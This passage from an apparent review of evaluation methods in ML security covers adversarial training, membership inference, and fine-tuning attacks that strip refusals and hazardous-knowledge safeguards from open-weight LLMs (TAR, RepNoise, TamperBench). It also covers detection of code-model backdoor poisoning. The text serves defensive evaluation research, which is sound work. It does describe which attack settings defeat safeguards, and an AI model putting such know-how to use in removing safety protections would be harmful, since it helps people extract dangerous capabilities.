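| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks, and higher ones improved robustness to query attacks. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 64% and 28%, respectively. These are percentage-point differences from the ensemble results, where scores rose from 2% to 66% against transfer attacks and from 20% to 48% against query attacks. Across all the learning rates tested, the single model's scores varied by 49 points against transfer attacks and 16 points against query attacks. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 20% to 11% and raised it against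 query attacks from 12% to 34%.

Better clean accuracy explains some of the gain against query attacks, but not most of it. The share of the ensemble's correct answers that survive the attack also rises, from 27% at a rate of 0.0001 to 52% at 0.1.

Zimmer and Karame explain the results by smoothness, meaning how gradually the model's loss changes as the input changes. A high learning rate makes it hard for training to settle in a narrow valley of the loss, so it tends to end in a flatter region, and flatter solutions tend to be smoother with respect to the input too. For a query attack, the smallest change δ that succeeds is bounded from below:

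‖δ‖ ≥ *c*/‖*g*‖ − 2σ*c*²/‖*g*‖³

Here *c* is how much the loss must rise before the label changes, *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and σ is the curvature, which is higher for less smooth models. More curvature lowers the bound, so a smaller change to the input may be enough to flip the label.

In transfer attacks, adversarial examples work best on smooth victims because the surrogates used to create them are usually smooth too. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of victims with those of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was about 0.25 for victims trained at high learning rates and approached 0 for those trained at low ones.

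The mathematical part of this second argument is weaker than the measurements. The paper derives an upper limit on the probability of transfer and claims that the limit falls as the victim becomes less smooth. But in the formula, more curvature in the victim raises the limit, and only the drop in gradient similarity can lower it. The argument therefore depends on that drop being large enough to outweigh the added curvature.

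The surrogates also kept the default training settings. A victim trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 may therefore have resisted transfer partly because it differed from the surrogates. An attacker who guessed the victim's learning rate could train surrogates to match. Varying the surrogates' learning rate along with the victim's would show how much of the protection remains when the two match.

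Small differences in these results are hard to interpret. The paper has four series of experiments, one for each setting, and all four include the default configuration. With that configuration, the single model's robust accuracy against query attacks is 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. This eight-point spread is half the range across learning rates. The changes against transfer attacks are far too large to be explained by noise of this size.

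Every learning rate favors robustness to one of the two attacks over the other, but other settings can reduce this trade-off. Lowering the single model's weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised its robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 41% and barely changed its robust accuracy against query attacks, though clean accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. Zimmer and Karame also searched 100 combinations of all four settings for high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy against whichever attack was more effective. For a single model, the best combination gave 87% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. Its learning rate was 0.13, close to the default, so the gain must have come mainly from the other settings, which included a batch size of 1,024 and a very low weight decay.

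Someone comparing two models trained at different learning rates needs to run both transfer and query attacks. The single model trained at 0.001 looks far safer than the one trained at 0.1 under a transfer attack, but somewhat less safe under a query attack.

### Robust overfitting

Tuning of this kind is no substitute for a dedicated defence. In the same study, a single model with adversarial training did better than the tuned model by 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 points against query attacks. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns and trains it on the altered inputs. It looks for parameters θ that solve

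min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

where *x* is a training input with label *y*, *f*_θ is the model, ℓ is the loss and δ is any permitted change. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the model to cope with it. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so most methods approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the limit.

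In ordinary training, extra epochs seldom reduce accuracy on new data much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that they do more harm in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first scheduled learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell for the rest of the run while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets.

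| Dataset | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at end of training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The best epoch is the one with the highest score on the test data, which makes the drops look slightly larger than they should. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues reserved 1,000 training images and used them to choose the epoch instead. For a smaller CIFAR-10 model, the epoch chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the epoch chosen on test data.

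Early stopping also changed how effective newer defences appeared. TRADES, one of the best known, balances clean accuracy against robustness and had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and evaluation attack when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best epoch. TRADES itself depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

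Under the paper's own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the early-stopped models scored 55.0% for TRADES and 56.8% for plain training. Plain training scored only 48.6% at the end of its run. Stopping only TRADES early would therefore have put it about six points ahead, although it trails by almost two when both are stopped early.

Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including penalties on large parameters and two ways of altering the training images. Without early stopping, none of these did better than early stopping itself. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave the clearest improvement, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

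### Inconsistent settings in adversarial training

Early stopping could not fully explain why plain training caught up, because the released code for TRADES also stopped early. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings of 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10 and found many other differences. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. Only two methods stopped training early.

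Weight decay mattered most. For plain adversarial training of a large image model, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 49.45% to 56.60%, while clean accuracy only rose from 85.87% to 86.07%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher at 0.0002, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean accuracy alone would have picked that value and lost 4.5 points of robust accuracy.

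TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for plain training. Pang and colleagues later ran both methods with both values. The table shows robust accuracy for one architecture under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

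TRADES leads by about two points when both methods use the same weight decay. With the values from the earlier studies, plain training leads by 1.3 points. The finding that early stopping alone could match TRADES was therefore partly due to an unnoticed difference in weight decay, and TRADES does have a small advantage. Comparing plain training at 0.0002 with TRADES at 0.0005 would instead have exaggerated TRADES's lead to five points.

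Batch size had a similar effect when the learning rate stayed the same. At a learning rate of 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. Multiplying the learning rate by four, in line with the batch size, brought robust accuracy back to 55.49%. Most of the loss had therefore come from a learning rate that no longer suited the batch size. The poisoning experiments on code did not rule out the same explanation.

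Pang and colleagues warn that their preferred values may not suit other datasets. Their results support the need to match settings more strongly than they support 0.0005 as the right weight decay.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe when training allows larger changes to the input and fairly mild when the changes are small. Two defences trained with different limits on those changes will therefore lose different amounts of robustness if both train for the same long time. Researchers now have remedies besides early stopping, such as better data augmentation and methods that favour flat regions of the loss. If a method uses one of these remedies and its baseline does not, both need early stopping. Otherwise, the remedy may be credited with a gain that early stopping alone would have produced.

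Faster versions of adversarial training have a separate problem called catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast methods rely on extensive hidden tuning, which is often necessary to avoid this instability. If a method trains in one hour but needs twenty one-hour trial runs to find stable settings, it takes twenty-one hours in total, and a fair speed comparison has to count all of them.

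### Epochs and membership inference

A membership inference attack predicts whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the example and predicts "member" if the loss is low. Training lowers the loss on the training examples more than on new examples from the same source. Each additional epoch usually widens this gap, which makes members easier to identify.

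Researchers usually report AUROC, which here measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members (0.5 is no better than guessing). Many also report the detection rate at 1% false positives, the share of members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags one non-member in 100.

*Win-k* (Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy, 2025) fine-tuned small language models and then tested a membership-inference attack on 350 members and 350 non-members. The attack averages the model's confidence over short runs of tokens and uses the lowest averages to predict membership. For a model with 160 million parameters, AUROC was close to 0.5 before fine-tuning, rose substantially after the first epoch and again after the second, and rose only slightly after the third. Comparing a model fine-tuned for one epoch with another fine-tuned for three would therefore mostly measure the effect of the extra epochs.

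They also cut the same long news texts to 32, 64 or 128 tokens, keeping two epochs of training.

| Model | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.862 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.978 |

Longer texts give the attack more tokens to average, so a shorter input limit can make a model look more private. Arkhmammadova and colleagues reported the best result from many attack settings. This probably makes all these figures a little too high, but it is unlikely to have created the trend.

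More epochs usually mean more training as well as more repetition. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) separated the two by keeping the total amount of text constant in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained one language model with 44 million parameters for one epoch on a full dataset, and another for two epochs on half of it. Their attack compares the model's loss on an example with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained with the example and some without. The attack's AUROC was 0.620 for one epoch on the full dataset and 0.744 for two epochs on half. After the first of those two epochs it was only 0.628, so most of the increase came from repetition rather than from the smaller dataset.

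They also trained a model with 140 million parameters for ten epochs, and AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last. But in both experiments, when the attack was allowed very few false positives, its detection rate was lower in the later epochs than in the earlier ones. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about extra epochs by reporting different metrics.

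The learning rate mattered too. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained a model of the same size for a single epoch. It had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.573 after the first epoch of the ten-epoch run. They attribute the gap to very different learning rates. A checkpoint saved after one epoch of a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained for only one epoch.

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from a much larger training run. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the final 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They paired similar documents, inserted one of each pair at random into the training data and left the other out. Their reference was the published model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. No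 real attacker would have such a good reference, so the results are close to a best case for this kind of attack.

For scientific papers, the attack detected 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These exposures were copies scattered through one training run, not epochs, but they show how quickly repetition raises the risk. The exact percentages are uncertain because the repeated papers had only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two non-members determined the threshold.

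The effect of a document on the model also depended on when it appeared in training, though this was not visible in the finished model. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates, the model's log-likelihood per token rose by 0.084 at its measured peak, and 21% of that increase remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, when the learning rate was much lower, the peak was only 0.022, but 82% remained. Both groups therefore ended with an increase of about 0.018. In a checkpoint from the middle of the run, recently used documents would have looked much more exposed than they were in the finished model.

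Banaei and colleagues also found that longer text does not always help the attacker. With each document inserted once and a separate threshold for each document type, the attack detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. This doesn't contradict the results for the news texts, because those compared shorter and longer versions of the same material, while posts and papers differ in much more than length.

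Some experimenters choose the number of epochs according to how well the attack works. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in many positions over several steps. After 15 epochs of fine-tuning, its attack reached an AUROC of 0.989. This made the task trivial and unlike practical use, so the main experiments used five epochs. The study also tested which number of epochs let the attack best separate members from non-members. As in a poisoning experiment, avoiding a saturated score helps when comparing attacks, but choosing the number of epochs to suit the attack gives a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary user.

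### Choosing when to stop

The experimenter should fix the stopping rule before running the final attacks and apply it to every model, including the baseline. The rule should specify the score, the data, how often to measure and the maximum training length. For example, an experimenter might write, "We trained for up to 200 epochs, measured robust accuracy on 1,000 validation images under a ten-step PGD attack after every epoch, and kept the epoch with the highest value." Different models may then stop at different epochs, which is fair because training them all for the same number of epochs could stop one when its score peaks and another well after.

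The score used to choose the epoch should match what the person training the model wants. For an undefended model, this is usually clean validation accuracy, or validation loss for a language model. For a model with adversarial training, it should be robust validation accuracy, since clean accuracy can stay level while robustness falls. If a defence must also keep a minimum clean accuracy, the rule can choose the most robust epoch among those that meet it. A quick attack is enough to choose the epoch, but the final score needs a stronger attack and separate test data.

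Where the budget allows, experimenters should also tune learning rate and weight decay equally for every model, using the same validation score as for early stopping. A baseline that uses a weight decay copied from an old paper can score several points lower, even if training stops at its best epoch.

In membership inference experiments, the non-members should come from a third set, split at random from the same source as the training data, rather than from the validation set. The stopping rule picks an epoch at which the loss on the validation examples is low, which makes them look slightly more like members. Taking non-members from a different source can distort the results far more. In the OLMo experiment, training on the inserted scientific papers raised the likelihood of held-out papers by 0.042 per token, while an inserted paper gained 0.023 from its own inclusion. Researchers who tested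 an attack against non-members from another field could have mistaken the first effect for membership.

Clean accuracy, or validation loss for a language model, belongs in the same table as the security score. In the learning-rate experiment, slower training raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 0% to 48%, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to 17%. A reader who saw only the first result would probably prefer the slower-trained model, but might change their mind after seeing the second. The table should also give the chosen epoch and the score at the end of training, so readers can tell how much of a defence's lead depends on when its training stopped.

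## Setting the strength of attacks and defences

A defence has to hold against whatever settings an attacker picks. The threat model states what an attacker knows, can change and can spend, and a claim that a defence works covers every attack that the threat model allows. If *A* is the set of those attacks, and ASR(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*, then

worst-case ASR of *d* = max over *a* in *A* of ASR(*d*, *a*)

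Experimenters can try only some of the attacks in *A*, so the highest ASR they find is a lower bound on the worst case. One successful attack refutes the claim, but failed attacks support it only if the experimenter searched hard for a better one.

### Fixed and searched settings

In the made-up results below, an experimenter runs one attack with three different settings against an undefended model and two defences, R and S.

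| Attack setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, defence R | ASR, defence S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 38% |

Someone who tests only setting 1, perhaps because an earlier paper did, will conclude that R cuts the ASR from 80% to 10%. But an attacker who tries all three settings reaches an ASR of 78% against R, almost as high as with no defence. S looks weaker than R at setting 1, but the ASR against S never exceeds 40% at any setting. The average ASRs don't show this difference because they are nearly equal, at 39% for R and 38% for S.

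Fixed attack settings suit experiments that compare victims. To test whether a longer input limit changes a model's ASR, an experimenter needs to run the same attack on both versions, because changing the attack too would confound the comparison. The result applies only to that attack at that setting. To claim more broadly that one victim is harder to attack than another, the experimenter needs to search for attack settings separately against each, since a fixed setting may happen to work better against one of them.

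### Two safeguards under repeated attack

The threat model is especially broad for open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it again. Several methods are meant to make safeguards survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two of these methods and found that small changes to the original tests could reverse the results.

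RepNoise, a method from Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. In the original tests, the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. It is mainly used to suppress hazardous knowledge. The tests measure this knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions about expert-level biology, chemistry and computer security, on which guessing would score 25%.

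The RepNoise tests had always used the training examples in the same order and generated answers without random sampling, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues began by shuffling the examples with five random seeds, keeping the original code, model and settings. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates the most successful attack made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

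They also reran three published attacks on TAR's biology safeguard with five seeds each. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before the safeguard was added. The best run matters because an attacker can test each fine-tuned model and keep the one that works.

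Qi and colleagues then kept the listed settings but replaced each study's own training program with a widely used library. The attacks became more consistent and generally more successful. The programs differed in details such as which tokens counted towards the loss, so a list of hyper-parameters does not fully define an attack.

Qi and colleagues examined why one attack on TAR often failed, and found that extremely large gradients made the loss jump in the first few updates. Changing only the learning-rate schedule made the attack succeed consistently. TAR's resistance may therefore have depended partly on unstable training. Experimenters can check for this by plotting the attack's loss. A sudden jump suggests that the attack's settings were unsuitable for the model, so the attack's failure is poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

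The scoring method also affected the results. TAR's first released model scored about 25% on the biology questions before any attack, so its knowledge of the subject appeared to have been removed. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format of the underlying Llama 3 model and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from the TAR model's replies. The TAR model then scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

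The original TAR paper reported an average over 28 biology attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small set of added parameters, and both largely broke the safeguard. If two attacks reached 70% accuracy and the other 26 stayed at 25%, the average would be only 28%. Adding variants of a failing attack makes the average look better without making the model safer.

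### What the original authors had claimed

Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that high learning rates could break RepNoise, and they tested three rates in a narrow range, with the highest less than three times the lowest. Their caveat covers failures at higher rates but not the runs with shuffled data, which used the same three rates.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced TAR's sensitivity to data order to a software fault. A library for distributed training had replaced their random seeds with a default one, so their test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's simulated attacks. This resembles testing a classifier on its training examples, and the study's list of settings would not have revealed it. After correcting the fault, they found the same variability that Qi and colleagues had found in attacks of 1,000 updates, but consistent resistance for the first 500.

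They also found that the prompt-format problem arose because the data meant to preserve TAR's harmless knowledge contained a significant amount of the material TAR was supposed to forget. Qi and colleagues confirmed that models retrained on cleaned data no longer had this weakness, but found the new biology model too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 updates, but the revised version claims only hundreds and gives 500 as an example of a reasonable limit. Within that limit, TAR does much better than the alternatives. Its accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, each repeated with three seeds, compared with 61% to 66% for four other safeguards and 70.5% for the unprotected model. TAR also lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 points across its three versions.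 According to the paper, TAR's resistance varies against LoRA-style attacks and at some unfamiliar learning rates.

The attacks in the test set also influenced the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR, and they included a simulated form of one in its training. Accuracy after the two full-length attacks of that kind then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Average accuracy after the other 24 must therefore have fallen by about eight points, so the change also helped against other attacks. Still, once a defence has been trained against an attack, a fair test also needs attacks that played no part in the defence's development.

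### How long an attack should last

A limit of 500 updates is hard to judge without knowing how many an attacker could run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of its own fine-tuning attacks with those in ten earlier studies. The table shows some of its figures. The last column gives the number of examples processed, including repeats, which is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size.

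| Study | Longest run, in updates | Largest batch | Updates × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study with the shortest limit | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Earlier study with the longest limit | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| An earlier study with larger batches | 398 | 32 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

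Multiplying the number of updates in a study's longest run by its largest batch size gives an upper limit on the number of examples used, because the two figures may come from different experiments. The number of updates is still a poor measure of an attack's size. The earlier study with the most updates processed one example at a time, so it may have used fewer examples than the study with 398 updates. O'Brien and colleagues warn that differences in models, data and other settings make such comparisons difficult.

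A short attack can be convincing evidence if it succeeds, because a safeguard that eight training updates can remove is fragile. If the attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard would survive 1,000 updates.

O'Brien and colleagues studied a different kind of safeguard, filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data so that their models of 6.9 billion parameters would never learn it. The models resisted up to 10,000 updates on such text, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At that speed, extending an attack from 500 to 1,000 updates takes less than an hour, or a few hours with batches of 64. An attacker who can run 500 updates could probably run 1,000, so the limit of 500 describes how long TAR lasts better than it describes an attacker's resources.

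O'Brien and colleagues ran long fine-tuning attacks but tested few settings. They list one learning rate, and their main results average four runs, two that trained all the parameters and two that used LoRA. A different learning rate might have worked better, as it did in some tests of RepNoise. They also tried other kinds of attack, and none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. That combination is outside a threat model limited to fine-tuning, but a real attacker could use it.

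### Searching separately for each model and attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searches for good attack settings instead of using fixed ones. It tests 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful material, and two fine-tune it on harmless text. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing its parameters.

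For nearly every pair of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next one. Each trial produced a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Each pair's reported score came from the most harmful trial that lowered accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%.

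The cap excludes attacks that remove a model's refusals but also ruin its abilities. Without it, the most harmful setting of one attack cut Qwen3-8B's general accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model might comply with every request but give little useful help.

At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised the score above 0.74 within the cap. Most of the published defences made little difference. The best attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without a defence and 0.87 with the CRL defence. TAR lowered the maximum by 0.12, but the model with TAR had a general accuracy of about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and accuracy rose to 24% with a more lenient grader.

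A lower harmfulness score does not always mean a stronger safeguard. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

The cap also adds some noise to the results. Hossain and colleagues measured general accuracy on 560 questions, so for a model that starts at 45%, a 10% relative drop is 4.5 percentage points, or about 25 questions. For the TAR model, it is only about ten. A few lucky or unlucky answers could therefore decide whether a trial qualified. The search also seems to have used the same harmful prompts to choose the best trial and to report its score, which would make the maximum slightly too high. Neither problem is likely to explain scores as high as 0.87.

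### What the benchmark keeps fixed

The search varied the learning rate, its schedule, the maximum number of updates, the prompt format and, for LoRA attacks, the number of added parameters. All the fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 training examples, a batch size of 16 per device, the same optimizer and a nominal setting of one epoch.

The one-epoch setting is confusing because the search allowed up to 1,024 updates. On a single device, one epoch of 1,350 examples takes only 85 updates, so 1,024 would take about 12 epochs. In the training library that Hossain and colleagues used, a limit on updates normally overrides the number of epochs, so the longer runs probably repeated the data. If the epoch limit applied instead, the four highest update limits (128, 256, 512 and 1,024) would all have produced the same run. A log of the updates completed in each trial would show which limit applied.

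Hossain and colleagues varied two settings that the main search had held fixed, the optimizer and the number of harmful examples, in a separate experiment with a LoRA attack on one model. Allowing other optimizers did not improve the best score. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to around 0.7, though this may also have reduced the model's general abilities.

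The attack on internal representations used a configuration from earlier work, with no search for better settings, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. This attack scored comparatively low against the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the comparison is unfair because most of the other attacks were tuned over 40 trials. The low scores may reflect a weak attack or an unsuitable setting.

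### The defence's own settings

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, mostly with the settings from the original papers, but those settings did not always work. One defence had little effect until they raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value. Another damaged the model when they trained with it for the published 50 epochs, so they used five.

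They then tuned two of the defences, using 30 trials for each, against a weakened attack that was limited to 64 updates and had only 2% harmful examples in its training data. They found the best weakened attack on the undefended model, tuned each defence against it, and then searched for new weak and strong attacks on the model with the tuned defence.

Under the weakened attack, tuning helped considerably in some cases, such as lowering the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B with a defence called Booster from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every combination scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning. A paper that reported only the weakened attack could have presented Booster as a near-complete solution for this model. That claim might be fair for a fine-tuning service that limits and screens its customers' data, but not for a model that anyone can download and train for as long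 as they like.

The opposite error is to dismiss a defence after trying only one of its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined a method that tries to find poisoned examples before they can plant a backdoor. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers.
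2. Find the direction in which these representations vary the most.
3. Score each example by its distance from the average in that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

If *R*(*x*) is the representation of example *x*, *R̄* is the average representation and *v* is the direction, the score is

score(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

The method can fail if the poisoned examples differ from the others mainly in some other direction. When Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code, they found that using ten or more directions worked better than using one. Later studies usually used ten and removed 1.5 times the known number of poisoned examples, a factor carried over from the image work.

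Le and colleagues tried 28 settings. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, took the representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. They tested each setting on models that summarize Python code, with three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates. The triggers were the fixed and grammar types described earlier and an adaptive type that varied with the surrounding code. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% in all nine cases. At a poisoning rate of 1%, both the usual setting and the best setting reduced it to zero. The table shows the ASR after the defence at the higher rates.

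| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, and that the best setting lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. However, their results show a lower ASR in only five of them, because both settings gave 0% in the sixth. Across the five, the average reduction is 50 points, but individual reductions range from less than one point to almost 96.

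Some of the gain may come from removing more data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the usual rule removes 7.5% of the examples, while the search could remove 10% or 15%. Summary quality hardly changed, so losing more clean examples may have been acceptable in this experiment.

### Who chooses last

The best settings in the spectral-signature study show what the method could do if the defender already knew the trigger type and the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues chose them after measuring the ASR for each attack separately. In practice, the defender usually has to commit to a setting first, and the attacker can then respond. For any set of defence and attack settings,

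max over *a* of [min over *d* of ASR(*d*, *a*)] ≤ min over *d* of [max over *a* of ASR(*d*, *a*)]

An experiment can let the defender pick the best setting for each attack, or it can make the defender pick one setting and let the attacker pick the best attack on it. The defender's loss can be much higher in the second case, which is the one that matters when the defender must choose first.

Le and colleagues' results suggest that the number of directions makes a large difference at a poisoning rate of 1%. Settings with fewer than ten directions left an average ASR of 97.8%, compared with 10.8% for settings with ten or more. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, by 6.4 and 1.5 points, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a real advantage. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked best everywhere. A defender who chose a few directions because they worked well at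 5% would be vulnerable to an attacker who poisoned 1%.

Measuring the ASR for each defence setting is slow because the experimenter has to retrain the model every time. The whole study took 1,260 hours on a graphics processor, or five hours for each of its 252 combinations. Earlier studies often saved time by using recall, the share of poisoned examples that the defence removes, to choose settings. Across all combinations, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is plausible because a defence can remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave enough to plant the backdoor.

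Le and colleagues recommend using the share of the remaining data that is clean, which had a correlation of 0.76. But when the poisoning rate and the share of data removed are both fixed, this measure ranks the settings in the same order as recall. Most of its advantage should therefore come from comparing different poisoning rates, which the defender cannot choose. It is puzzling, then, that the correlation at a single rate of 5% was −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the new measure, since the two should have ranked the settings almost identically.

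A later test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, also shows the limits of measures that take little compute. With a grammar trigger, two settings left the same share of clean data, 99.9568%, but the ASR was 100% after one and 50% after the other. Such measures can help narrow the search, but the final comparison requires retraining the models and measuring the ASR.

### Setting a search budget for each side

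Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated threat model to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows exactly what the test covered, though the rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. Experimenters testing a defence should specify the attacker's tools and budget in a similar way before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to set the limit just below the point where the defence fails.

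Computing time, including time spent on failed trials, is usually a better unit for the budget than the number of updates. If data or queries are scarce for the attacker, they need their own limits. The budget should reflect the attacker's likely resources. A limit based on the laboratory's own resources is legitimate, but the paper should then say that an attacker with more resources might do better.

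The experimenter first tunes the defence on practice attacks and validation data, and then freezes it. The attack search starts from scratch on the frozen defence and includes kinds of attack that were not used in the tuning. When an experiment compares several defences, each gets the same tuning budget and its own attack search, because the best attack on one defence may work poorly on another.

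The experimenter should run the same attack search on the undefended model as a control. If 40 trials cannot break the undefended model either, their failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works. The experimenter should also use part of the attack budget for tests aimed at how the defence works, as Qi and colleagues did after examining the loss curves for TAR.

The number of trials limits what a failed search can rule out. If a share *q* of the settings in the search range would break the defence, then *n* random trials all miss them with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 5%, a search of 40 trials has about a 13% chance of missing them all. Forty failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a weakness that covers more than about 7% of the range. A program that learns from earlier trials may do better, but only if near misses help it choose better settings.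 Neither kind of search tests settings outside its range.

Researchers should choose the best attack using one set of inputs and report its score on another. Their main result should be the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the chosen attacks, alongside the result for each kind of attack. They can also report an average if they explain which attacks it includes.

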